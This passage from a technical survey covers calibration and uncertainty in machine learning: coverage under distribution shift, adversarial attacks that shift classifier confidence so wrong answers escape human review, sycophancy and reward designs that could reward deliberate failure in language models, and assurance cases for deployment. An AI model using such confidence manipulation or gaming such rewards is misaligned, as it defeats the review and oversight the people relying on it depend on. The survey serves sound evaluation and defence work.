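All these guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the calibration set. Suppose the share of night photographs rises from 20 to 50 percent in winter. If coverage stays at 97 percent by day and 62 percent at night, overall coverage falls from 90 to 79.5 percent, even though the classifier has not changed. Nothing in its output shows that the guarantee has failed.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of confidence estimates under distribution shift. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), their main finding was that classifiers lost calibration even where they kept some of their accuracy. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that corrections fitted after training were inadequate under shift and that ensembles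 performed better.

Hekler and colleagues tested recent, underconfident image classifiers on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures and on real shifts. Their calibration error was substantially lower than on ordinary pictures, while that of older classifiers rose. The recent classifiers probably improved partly because their accuracy fell towards their confidence, which had been too low. This coincidence gives no protection against a larger shift, and some of the recent classifiers did become slightly overconfident.

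Results on satellite images are less encouraging. Even after temperature scaling, one foundation model in *Beyond Accuracy* had an ECE of 0.40 under artificial cloud at the third severity level. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the model's last stage with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that tends to be less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

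**Reweighting** can restore coverage if the developer knows how the inputs have changed. In the winter example, night photographs are now 50/20 = 2.5 times as common as in the calibration set, and daytime ones 50/80 = 0.625 times as common. The developer gives each calibration score the matching weight and chooses the cut-off so that scores at or below it carry 90 percent of the total weight, including a share for the new photograph. This adds three assumptions:

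- The relation between photographs and labels has stayed the same, so a given photograph is as likely as before to show a stop sign.
- The developer knows the ratios, which in practice usually means estimating them.
- Every kind of input in use also occurs in the calibration set. No weight can make up for a complete lack of snow.

Reweighting also reduces precision. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 800 daytime and 200 night photographs, that is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640.

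*Certify or Refuse* (2026) applies similar assumptions to abstention. Its method uses labelled data from the old source and unlabelled data from the new one, and assumes that no input is more than a fixed number of times as common in the new source as in the old. The method either certifies an abstention rule or refuses to, and a rule cannot pass by abstaining on every input.

**Giving recent cases more weight** helps when conditions drift and the developer can't say how. The developer can use only the latest cases, or reduce each case's weight by 1 percent whenever a newer one arrives. The guaranteed coverage is then the target, 1 − α, minus twice the weighted average distance between the old cases' distributions and the new case's distribution. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If it is 0.02 for every old case, a 90 percent target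 still guarantees 86 percent coverage. Developers almost never know these distances, so they choose the weights by judgement. Angelopoulos and Bates used a moving window to predict temperatures around the world. Coverage recovered quickly after a sudden change in the data, but they could not calculate a formal bound on coverage.

**Adjusting the cut-off after every outcome** requires no assumption about the data. For a 10 percent error rate, the system could raise the cut-off by 0.009 after each miss and lower it by 0.001 after each success. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and the adjustments keep the cut-off close to that range, so the rises and falls must nearly cancel, which can happen only if about one prediction in ten is a miss. Over 10,000 photographs, the error rate must be within about one percentage point of the target.

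However, the system has to receive the correct answer after each prediction, which a car on the road usually can't do. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a day of overly large prediction sets can offset a run of misses at nightfall. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for language models that choose among fixed options, needs labels less often. It assumes that a labelled batch may arrive after each change in conditions, and it updates the model only if this improves accuracy on the new data without harming results on the old.

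No method can promise both useful answers and a low error rate under every possible shift. As *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, a guarantee that holds for any data must either assume something about the shift or allow the system to abstain. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that guaranteed coverage is of limited use if the intervals become too wide to inform a decision, and recommends a reliable way to abstain in such cases.

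### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can alter a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. If a person reviews only low-confidence answers, the attacker can overload the reviewers by lowering the confidence of right answers, or help wrong answers avoid review by raising their confidence. Tests that measure only accuracy will not detect either attack.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small changes that raise or lower the loss while keeping the predicted label the same. Their most harmful attack on a conventionally trained ImageNet classifier lowered the probability of the correct label by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255. It raised the calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 percent without changing accuracy. For an adversarially trained classifier, the worst attack raised the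 error from 9.0 to 13.5 percent. Adversarial training therefore reduced the harm from these attacks, but that classifier was less well calibrated to begin with.

Emde and colleagues also calculated how bad calibration can become under any attack within a given L2 radius. They used randomized smoothing, which can guarantee a range for the confidence as well as an unchanged label. Suppose a prediction has a confidence of 0.8 and an attacker can move it anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. If the answer is right, the worst case is 0.7, which raises the prediction's Brier score from 0.04 to 0.09. If the answer is wrong, the worst case is 0.9, which raises the score from 0.64 to 0.81. Averaging these worst-case scores over all predictions gives an exact upper limit on the Brier score, given the confidence ranges.

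The ECE is harder to bound because errors in the same bin can cancel. If a bin holds one right and one wrong answer, moving the right answer's confidence to 0.7 and the wrong answer's to 0.9 gives an average of 0.8, which is 0.3 above the accuracy of 0.5. Moving both to 0.9 increases the gap to 0.4. An attacker can also move predictions into other bins. Emde and colleagues write the search for the worst combination as a mixed-integer program and solve it approximately. Their solution may fall below the true maximum, so it is an estimate of the worst case and not a proven limit.

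The table shows their results for smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers. Calibration training is adversarial training that uses attacks on calibration. The last column gives the results for the better of its two versions.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Estimated worst calibration error, adversarial training | Estimated worst calibration error, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
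| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Calibration training helps at larger radii, but an error of 47 percent still leaves the confidence almost useless to anyone who expects such an attack. On ImageNet, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. The calculation also includes a prediction only if smoothing can certify its label at the given radius, so it leaves out inputs where an attacker can change the label as well.

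### Prediction sets that withstand attack

An attacked photograph is no longer exchangeable with the clean ones in the calibration set, so the attacker can push the correct label out of the prediction set. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits a 2022 study by Gendler and colleagues with showing that ordinary conformal prediction loses its coverage under L2 attacks. The attacker can also leave the correct label in the set and add many wrong ones, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out. Coverage then looks normal, but the sets are less useful.

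Robust conformal prediction raises the cut-off by the most that an attacker could add to a label's score. In the road-sign example, the cut-off was 0.93. If no permitted change can raise any label's score by more than 0.04, the new cut-off is 0.97. Whenever the correct label scores at most 0.93 on the clean photograph, it scores at most 0.97 on the attacked one, so coverage stays at 90 percent or more. But the system now outputs every label whose probability is at least 0.03. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, it outputs all three labels, even if nobody has attacked the photograph.

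The limit on the change in score can come from randomized smoothing or from a network with bounded sensitivity. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that earlier smoothing methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each input to keep the sets reasonably small. Its own method records only whether each copy's score passes a threshold, and it produces smaller sets with far fewer copies, for example 150 on CIFAR-10. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number of noisy copies to one.

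*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks with bounded sensitivity and offers the option of keeping the ordinary sets, rather than enlarging them, and calculating how far their coverage could fall under attack. Suppose 850 of the 999 calibration scores are at most 0.89. An attack that adds up to 0.04 can't push those scores above the cut-off of 0.93, so coverage under attack should stay near 85 percent or higher. The paper's bound holds for attacks of every size at once. An owner who expects few attacks may prefer this to larger sets for every photograph.

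Making the classifier more robust can also enlarge the sets, even on clean pictures. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. At about 90 percent coverage on clean pictures, the average set had 8.4 labels with the best method, 32.9 with training on ordinary PGD attacks and 73.7 with the worst. Coverage alone barely distinguishes these classifiers, so an evaluation of prediction sets should also report their average size on clean and attacked inputs.

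## Testing the confidence of language models

A road-sign classifier gives each photograph one label and one probability, but a language model can word the same answer in dozens of ways, give a different answer on the next attempt, and output a stated confidence that doesn't match its word probabilities. Evaluators therefore have to decide which answer to score, who judges whether it is correct, and which signal counts as confidence before they can draw a reliability diagram.

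### Choosing the answer, the judge and the signal

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the capital of Australia. An evaluator can score the assistant's confidence against the one response the user sees, or against the share of correct responses over 100 attempts. The two scores can differ a lot, and the choice between them depends on how the confidence will be used.

A program judges the response when the question is multiple choice or the answer is code with tests. For short written answers, the judge is usually another language model, which compares the response with a reference answer. Mistakes by the judge, or in the reference answers, look like calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95 percent confidence and 95 are right. If the judge rejects ten of the right answers, measured accuracy is 85 percent and the model appears overconfident. Such mistakes can be common.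 The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse checked that benchmark in 2025 and suggested that around 30 percent of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions may be incorrect.

Evaluators can choose from four main signals of confidence.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | Almost none | Low for a right answer that has many possible wordings |
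| Stated percentage | Text only | A few words, plus any reasoning | Nearly always high, and depends on how the user asks |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | Several full responses and a comparison of their meanings | High when the model repeats the same mistake |
| Probe of internal activations | The model's internals and labelled examples | Less than one word of output | May not carry over to new tasks |

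Token probabilities measure a model's confidence in a particular wording. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.45, "It's Canberra" 0.35 and "Sydney" 0.20, its likeliest wording has a probability of only 0.45, but the two wordings that name the right city total 0.80. Joint probability also falls as an answer gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.36. Evaluators often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.95 here, but that is an average per token and not the probability that the answer is right.

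Grouping repeated answers by meaning prevents differences in wording from counting as disagreement. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times, and eight answers mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, its confidence in Canberra is 0.8. But a model that has learned the wrong fact may answer "Sydney" all ten times, and this method would then give the wrong answer a confidence of 1.0.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether the model's answer is right. Subramani and colleagues compared probes with token probabilities on six language models. They also scored how useful each signal was for deciding whether to trust an answer, with 1 as a perfect score. For tool calls, in which a model sends a structured request to another program, raw probabilities scored 0.53, a simple correction of them scored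 0.78, and the best probe scored 0.88. The probe was more useful than the correction even though its calibration error was higher. For summaries of scientific papers, probes were hardly better than the correction.

### One response or many attempts

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish two things a model's confidence can refer to. Response calibration compares confidence with whether one particular response is right. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, or the share of responses that would be right if the model answered it infinitely many times.

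Suppose a model solves a question on 60 percent of attempts and states a confidence of 0.9. The squared error is 0.01 when the response is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, so the average is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

If a model states a confidence of 0.9 on a question it answers correctly 60% of the time, its average squared error on single responses is 0.33. Of this, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 comes from chance, because the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same question. The remaining (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 is the squared error in the model's estimate of its own ability. Yang and colleagues proved that the Brier score for single responses always exceeds the Brier score for capability by this chance component, averaged over questions. A stated confidence of 0.6 would measure capability perfectly, but its average squared error on single responses would still be 0.24.

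The difference between a model's success rate and the result of a single attempt matters when the model may try more than once. If a model solves a question on 10 percent of attempts, its first response is usually wrong, and anyone who judges by that response alone will predict that every later attempt will fail too. But the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9 percent.

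Yang and colleagues compared two ways to forecast the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem would succeed. One forecast used a perfect record of whether a single response was right, and the other used a probe trained to predict expected accuracy. They tested both on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. For Qwen3-8B with 64 attempts, the mean squared error was 0.154 for the perfect record and 0.013 for the probe. With one attempt, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.054 and 0.047.

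A capability estimate can also show where extra attempts are worthwhile. A second attempt at a question that the model solves 90 percent of the time adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the chance of success, while one at a question it solves 30 percent of the time adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. On MATH-500, dividing attempts according to these estimates solved more problems than giving every problem the same number. For gpt-oss-20b, using the model's own stated percentages worked about as well as using a probe.

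Other models' stated percentages were much less reliable. Yang and colleagues estimated each model's expected accuracy from 100 responses per question and used random confidence as a baseline. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.467, worse than the random baseline's 0.311. An isotonic correction lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.027. Much of that improvement is easy to get, though, because the model rarely answers these questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence near zero would score well.

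Capability calibration is the right measure for choosing which model should receive a question, or whether to attempt the question at all. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave its overconfident estimates on the open geometry problems before trying to solve them, so those estimates concerned its capability. Response calibration is more appropriate for deciding whether to act on an existing answer.

### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

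Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is one of the few sources that regularly publish calibration figures for leading models. For each of the exam's 2,500 expert-level questions, a model gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 percent, and another language model, o3-mini, grades the answer. The calibration error resembles the ECE but squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count more.

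| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0% | 83% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 20.3% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (August 2025) | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 25.3% | 50% |
| Third place, late 2026 | 46.4% | 51% |
| Second place, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20% |
| First place, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39% |

Calibration errors have fallen since the exam began, when models had accuracies below 10 percent and errors above 80 percent. But a model can lower its error by answering more questions correctly, without getting better at identifying which of its answers are wrong. In 2025, o1's average stated confidence was 93 percent. A model that stated 93 percent for every answer and was right 54.8 percent of the time would have an error of 38 percent, about the same as the current leader's. On HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question subset launched in September 2026, Claude Fable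 5.2 is right 80.2 percent of the time. A model with that accuracy that stated 93 percent for every answer would have an error of only 13 percent.

In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggested comparing each result with random confidence. When they replaced o3's stated percentages with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error was 36 percent, barely worse than o3's own 34 percent. The model's error was low mainly because it spread its confidence widely, and its confidence had no clear relation to its accuracy.

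A model with accuracy a that gives random confidence should have an error of roughly √(1/3 − a + a²). This comes to 29 percent for the current leader, whose actual error is 39 percent. (The formula is rough, giving 41 percent for o3, where Han and colleagues measured 36.) The second-placed model has an error of 20 percent, which is better than random confidence and the lowest of the 53 models with a published figure. That doesn't show that its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, since stating 66 percent every time would also give an error of about 20 percent. Publishing an AUROC beside each error would show whether it is.

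Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 is in fourth place with an accuracy of 46.1 percent, and Scale Labs lists no calibration error for it.

### Rewording the request and changing the answer

A useful confidence estimate should change when the answer changes, but not when only the wording does. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 language models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama and Mistral families. They kept each factual question the same but phrased the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".

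Confidence was mostly stable across phrasings. When the answer kept its meaning, the standard deviation of the confidence averaged between 1 and 11 percentage points on two of the question sets, depending on the method. Stated percentages were among the steadiest, at 1 to 2 points.

Stated confidence varied too little between answers with different meanings. Xia and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and found that, beyond the variation among equivalent answers, stated confidence differed by only 3 points on one question set and 7 on the other. A model that states 90 percent for "Canberra" might therefore state 87 percent for "Sydney", although both can't be right. Asking the model whether its answer is true, and using the probability of "true" as the confidence, separated the answers better, with differences of 18 and 25 points.

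Ordinary calibration measures can fail to detect that a confidence estimator ignores the answer it is scoring. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave an estimator the difficulty of each question but no information about the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, which would pass as good results in most evaluations, but its scores could not show which of two answers to the same question was more likely to be correct. This is a fault when someone uses the scores to choose between answers, but not in capability calibration, where the target is the question.

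The steadiness also has limits, since the test didn't rephrase the questions or change much about how the model should express its confidence. Han and colleagues changed the confidence instructions on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that o3 solves 97 percent of the time, by asking the model to explain its confidence as well as its answer. The calibration error fell from 24 to 9 percent, even though o3 didn't supply the explanation. Evaluators should therefore publish the exact prompt with any figure for stated confidence, and ideally repeat the test with several prompts.

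### Why training can harm calibration

A base model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good responses. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early measurement of how post-training affects confidence. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, ECE rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training.

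The two stages of training reward different things. Suppose that, given the evidence in a question, answer A has a 60 percent chance of being right and B has a 40 percent chance. The penalty used to train a base model is a proper score, so the model does best by giving A a probability of 0.6. If the later stage gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the model scores highest on average by always choosing A, and training pushes the probability of A towards 1. The model's accuracy may rise while its probabilities stop showing how likely its answers are to be right.

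Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses, can also worsen calibration, even in languages that the examples don't cover. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on exam questions in up to 42 languages, measuring confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. Tuning Gemma2-2B on one collection of examples raised its average accuracy from 32.6 to 37.2 percent, but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.051 to 0.317. In Yoruba, which the examples didn't include, confidence rose but accuracy did not.

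Tuning did not always worsen calibration. On a second exam, in 29 languages, it slightly lowered Mistral-7B's ECE, from 0.150 to about 0.13. Huang and colleagues also found a simple remedy, label smoothing, that needed no examples in the neglected languages. It trains the model to assign about 90 percent probability to the correct next token and spread the other 10 percent over the rest of the vocabulary. With label smoothing, Gemma2-2B's ECE after tuning was 0.044 instead of 0.317, at almost the same accuracy. These models have 2 to 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

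The chat format may contribute too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. They also cite research linking training on human feedback to sycophancy, in which a model shifts its confidence to agree with the user.

### Scoring that penalises wrong guesses

Tests can encourage overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If a model has a 10 percent chance of being right, it gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore end up with models that guess.

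Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. At a threshold of 75 percent the charge is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and a model with confidence p expects to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

by answering. This is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 80 percent confidence, answering gains 0.2 points on average, and at 70 percent it loses 0.2.

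The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. If the leader on Humanity's Last Exam answered every question, gaining one point for each correct answer and losing three for each wrong one, it would score 54.8 − 3 × 45.2, or about −81 points per 100 questions. A model that declined every question would score higher, with zero.

A score at a single threshold of 75 percent shows only whether the model can distinguish a chance of being right above 75 percent from one below it. The model might still confuse 80 percent with 99. Testing at several thresholds would reveal more. So would publishing a calibration score beside the accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to do. They consider the two reforms compatible.

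### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also put calibration into the training reward. In 2025 Damani and colleagues introduced RLCR, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers, states a confidence p and receives

correctness + 1 − (p − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right.

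The first term, for correctness, is needed because calibration alone would reward deliberate failure. Without it, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn the full 1 point, while an honest attempt with a 60 percent chance of success would earn 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76 on average. With it, the honest attempt earns 1.36 on average and the deliberate failure still earns 1.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a June paper from Cohere Labs, trains a model to give two confidence estimates. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the reward compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, so the method trains capability calibration and response calibration separately.

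Researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on new problems of the same kind and on three unfamiliar question sets. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge. Each table cell gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the smaller model, then the larger one.

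| Test | Reward for correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.028 / 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.149 / 0.130 | 0.093 / 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 / 0.418 | 0.161 / 0.144 | 0.082 / 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 / 0.942 | 0.546 / 0.437 | 0.296 / 0.399 |

Correctness-only training did the harm described earlier, raising ECE on GPQA from 0.419 to 0.609 for the smaller model and from 0.248 to 0.400 for the larger. Both calibration rewards brought ECE below its level before training, and the improvement extended to subjects absent from the training. On the mathematics problems, accuracy was slightly lower with CALIBER than with correctness-only training, by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. RLCR lowered accuracy much more in one case, with the larger model scoring 42.8 percent on GPQA, compared with 59.9 percent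 after correctness-only training and 58.0 percent with CALIBER.

The transfer is far from complete. On SimpleQA the models are right only about 5 percent of the time, and even with CALIBER their confidence is off by 30 to 40 points. On GPQA the smaller CALIBER model has an ECE of 0.093, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.585.

Finlay and colleagues tested whether the pairing of estimates and targets mattered by swapping the targets. For the larger model on GPQA, swapping raised the ECE from 0.025 to 0.143. For the smaller model on mathematics, it lowered the ECE slightly, from 0.028 to 0.024, so the evidence that the pairing matters comes mainly from the larger model and the unfamiliar tasks. They also used the mathematics test to choose which version of each model to keep, which may make the results in the table's first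 row look better than they should, but doesn't affect the other three rows.

### What companies report

Users of commercial models have little published evidence of how well calibrated those models are. In a September 2026 review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the public reports on nine models or model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The reports cover dozens of tests of capability and safety, but none gives a calibration result, although OpenAI had included one for GPT-4.

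They offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. The nine don't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so extending the finding to those models would require reading their system cards.

Companies already have most of the data they need to measure their models' calibration. They record which answers are right in their multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tests, so they would only have to collect the model's confidence in each answer. A buyer can also measure calibration by asking the model for a percentage confidence in each of its answers to a few hundred questions from the buyer's own work, though the result will apply only to that model version and prompt.

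### Long answers and agents

These measures don't work when an answer can't be marked simply right or wrong. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 factual claims, and 19 are right. A single mark for the whole text would ignore either the 19 correct claims or the error, which might matter more than all the rest. Evaluators can score each claim separately, but someone has to divide the text into claims and decide which are important. The confidences are also hard to combine. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the biography has only a 36 percent chance of containing no errors. The chance is higher if errors tend to occur together, for example because the model has confused two people with the same name.

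Grouping answers by meaning is also hard to apply to open-ended text. Ten short answers to a factual question fall into a few groups, but ten biographies may all differ in some detail. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider how to define confidence and correctness for open-ended text an unsolved research problem, and argue that companies should report calibration on simpler tasks in the meantime.

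An agent, a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, can be more confident about some parts of the task than others. Before sending a payment, it might be 95 percent sure that it has read the invoice correctly, 80 percent sure that the user wants to pay today, and 99 percent sure that the transfer will go through. A single percentage doesn't show which of these is in doubt. The agent needs to know, because it should ask the user if the request is ambiguous but look up any information it lacks.

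An evaluator also cannot judge an agent from its final answer alone. An overconfident mistake in an early step can ruin every later step, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend measuring calibration along the whole chain of reasoning. But many steps have no reference answer. A search that finds nothing may still have been sensible, and an agent may later recover from a bad step. Capability calibration also takes its target from repeated attempts, which are hard to arrange once the first attempt has sent money. A simulated bank would allow repeated attempts, but the evaluator would then have to show that the agent behaves the same way with a real bank.

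## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for deployment

An assessor deciding whether to approve a system may receive a certified accuracy, an estimated failure rate, a reliability diagram and a report of failed attacks. These measure different things, and no formula combines them into a decision. An assurance case organises them into a structured argument that divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

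The Department of Defense guidebook uses the term "assurance package" for a collection of arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Trustworthy here means that the system dependably does its job and avoids undesirable behaviour, and that people will dependably use it correctly. Testing the network alone cannot establish the last of these.

### A stop-sign detector on a shuttle bus

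Suppose a shuttle bus drives itself through a city at up to 20 km/h. A detector gives each camera image a probability that it shows a stop sign, and the shuttle stops if the probability is high enough. An attendant on board can take over. The main claim is that the shuttle misses at most one stop sign in 1,000, whatever the conditions. The developer offers this case:

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves uncovered | Control |
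|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 signs in daylight | 3,000 random daylight images of signs, with no misses | Night, snow, unfamiliar signs | A runtime monitor hands over to the attendant when an image is dark or unlike the test images |
| For 600 of 1,000 test images, no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value hides the sign | A verifier's proofs | 250 images that attacks broke, 150 undecided ones, and stickers | The shuttle also stops at every sign on a surveyed map |
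| Stated probabilities match how often signs are present | Reliability diagrams for dry and wet weather | Changes after release | A person labels a random sample of images every month |
| The network on board is the one the developer tested | Matching outputs on 1,000 images, and a limit on rounding error | Later changes to the software or processor | A start-up check disables the detector if either has changed |
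| The monitor and the handover work | 300 random images from outside the tested conditions, all flagged, and timed handovers | Conditions nobody thought of, and a tired attendant | Gradual release and a review of every incident |

The assessor looks for weaknesses in each row. For example, the 3,000 images may show only 60 different signs, photographed 50 times each. In the worst case, the images count as only 60 tests, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

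The controls need the same scrutiny. The map does not include temporary signs at roadworks, so the attendant has to drive through the roadworks, and the operator has to know where they are.

Claims that pass separately can also fail together. Suppose the images do show 3,000 different signs, and 2 percent of the signs on the route appear in conditions outside the tests, where the detector might miss all of them. The 300 flagged images show that the monitor overlooks at most 1 percent of such cases. If the attendant never misses a sign after a handover, the overall miss rate is at most

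0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 1% × 100% ≈ 0.12%.

The total is just over the limit of 0.1 percent, so the evidence doesn't support the main claim. With 4,000 clean daylight images, the total would be 0.09 percent, and the evidence would support the claim with at least 90 percent confidence.

Runtime monitors are a common way to fill gaps like these. The guidebook describes a decision module that switches between a high-performing network and a less capable but more dependable alternative. The module might check whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the output. But the developer then has to test the monitor, the alternative, the switching and any unexpected interactions. If the alternative is a person, the tests also have to cover attention, fatigue and response time.

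### Setting thresholds from the cost of errors

The shuttle needs a probability above which it stops. If a needless stop costs C₁ and a missed sign costs C₂, stopping is cheaper on average whenever p × C₂ is greater than (1 − p) × C₁, or

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂).

If a missed sign is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the shuttle should stop whenever the probability of a stop sign is above 1 percent. This rule works only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the detector gives a probability of 0.9 percent to each image in a group, but 3.6 percent of them contain a stop sign. The shuttle drives on. If the harm of a needless stop is counted as 1, the average harm of driving on is 0.036 × 99, or about 3.6 per image, while the average for stopping would have been less than 1.

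A low threshold also has drawbacks. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-weapons detector whose developers are rewarded for detecting attacks. They train it with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, and false alarms may become so common that the detector is useless. If it tests the air every ten minutes and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, it will produce about ten false alarms a week, and its users may learn to ignore them. The guidebook warns against standard measures that weight both kinds of error equally, because commanders rarely do.

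The consequences of errors should also determine the pass mark. A shuttle that meets 200 stop signs a day and misses one in 1,000 will miss one every five days. If one missed sign in 1,000 leads to a collision, a single shuttle will have a collision about every 14 years, but a fleet of 50 will have one about every 100 days. A pass mark that was reasonable for a trial with one shuttle may be much too loose for the fleet.

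Combining the results in a single score can obscure a serious weakness. Suppose a detector scores 99 out of 100 for accuracy, 95 for calibration and 25 for robustness. Its average of 73 might pass, although an attacker can still hide three signs in four. The main claim depends on all the smaller claims being true, so higher accuracy on ordinary images can't make up for poor robustness to altered ones.

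A developer can respond to a failed claim by adding a control, as in the map for the shuttle, but the new argument needs its own evidence. Uncertainty also accumulates across claims. If five claims each hold with 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all five hold is only guaranteed to be at least 75 percent. To guarantee 95 percent overall, each claim needs 99 percent.

### What official documents ask for

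Five official documents show how far regulators and standards bodies expect developers to go. The Pentagon's guidebook, dated 27 February 2025 in Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, advises government test teams. It recommends formal methods to supplement physical testing, but describes applying them to machine learning as still largely a research area.

Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which examines systems in realistic use. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and include examples unlike the training data. Tests of how well a system survives attack must cover poisoned training data, evasion and extraction. Each programme also needs a plan for monitoring the system after release. Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries up to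 July 2026, records no change to the manual since December 2024. (The Department of War is the Pentagon's newer, secondary name.)

The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because test procedures for them are not yet mature. It therefore leaves out the language models that the Pentagon is now adopting fastest.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists pilots and other staff or works with them as a team. Under the guidance, applicants should define the operating conditions and verify that the trained model is stable and robust within them. EASA accepts formal methods as one possible way to verify this. It had studied these methods with Collins Aerospace, using a predictor of remaining bearing life like the one described earlier. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications based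 on the guidance.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, is the only one of the five devoted to proof. It explains how to choose and apply formal methods to show that a neural network is robust. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

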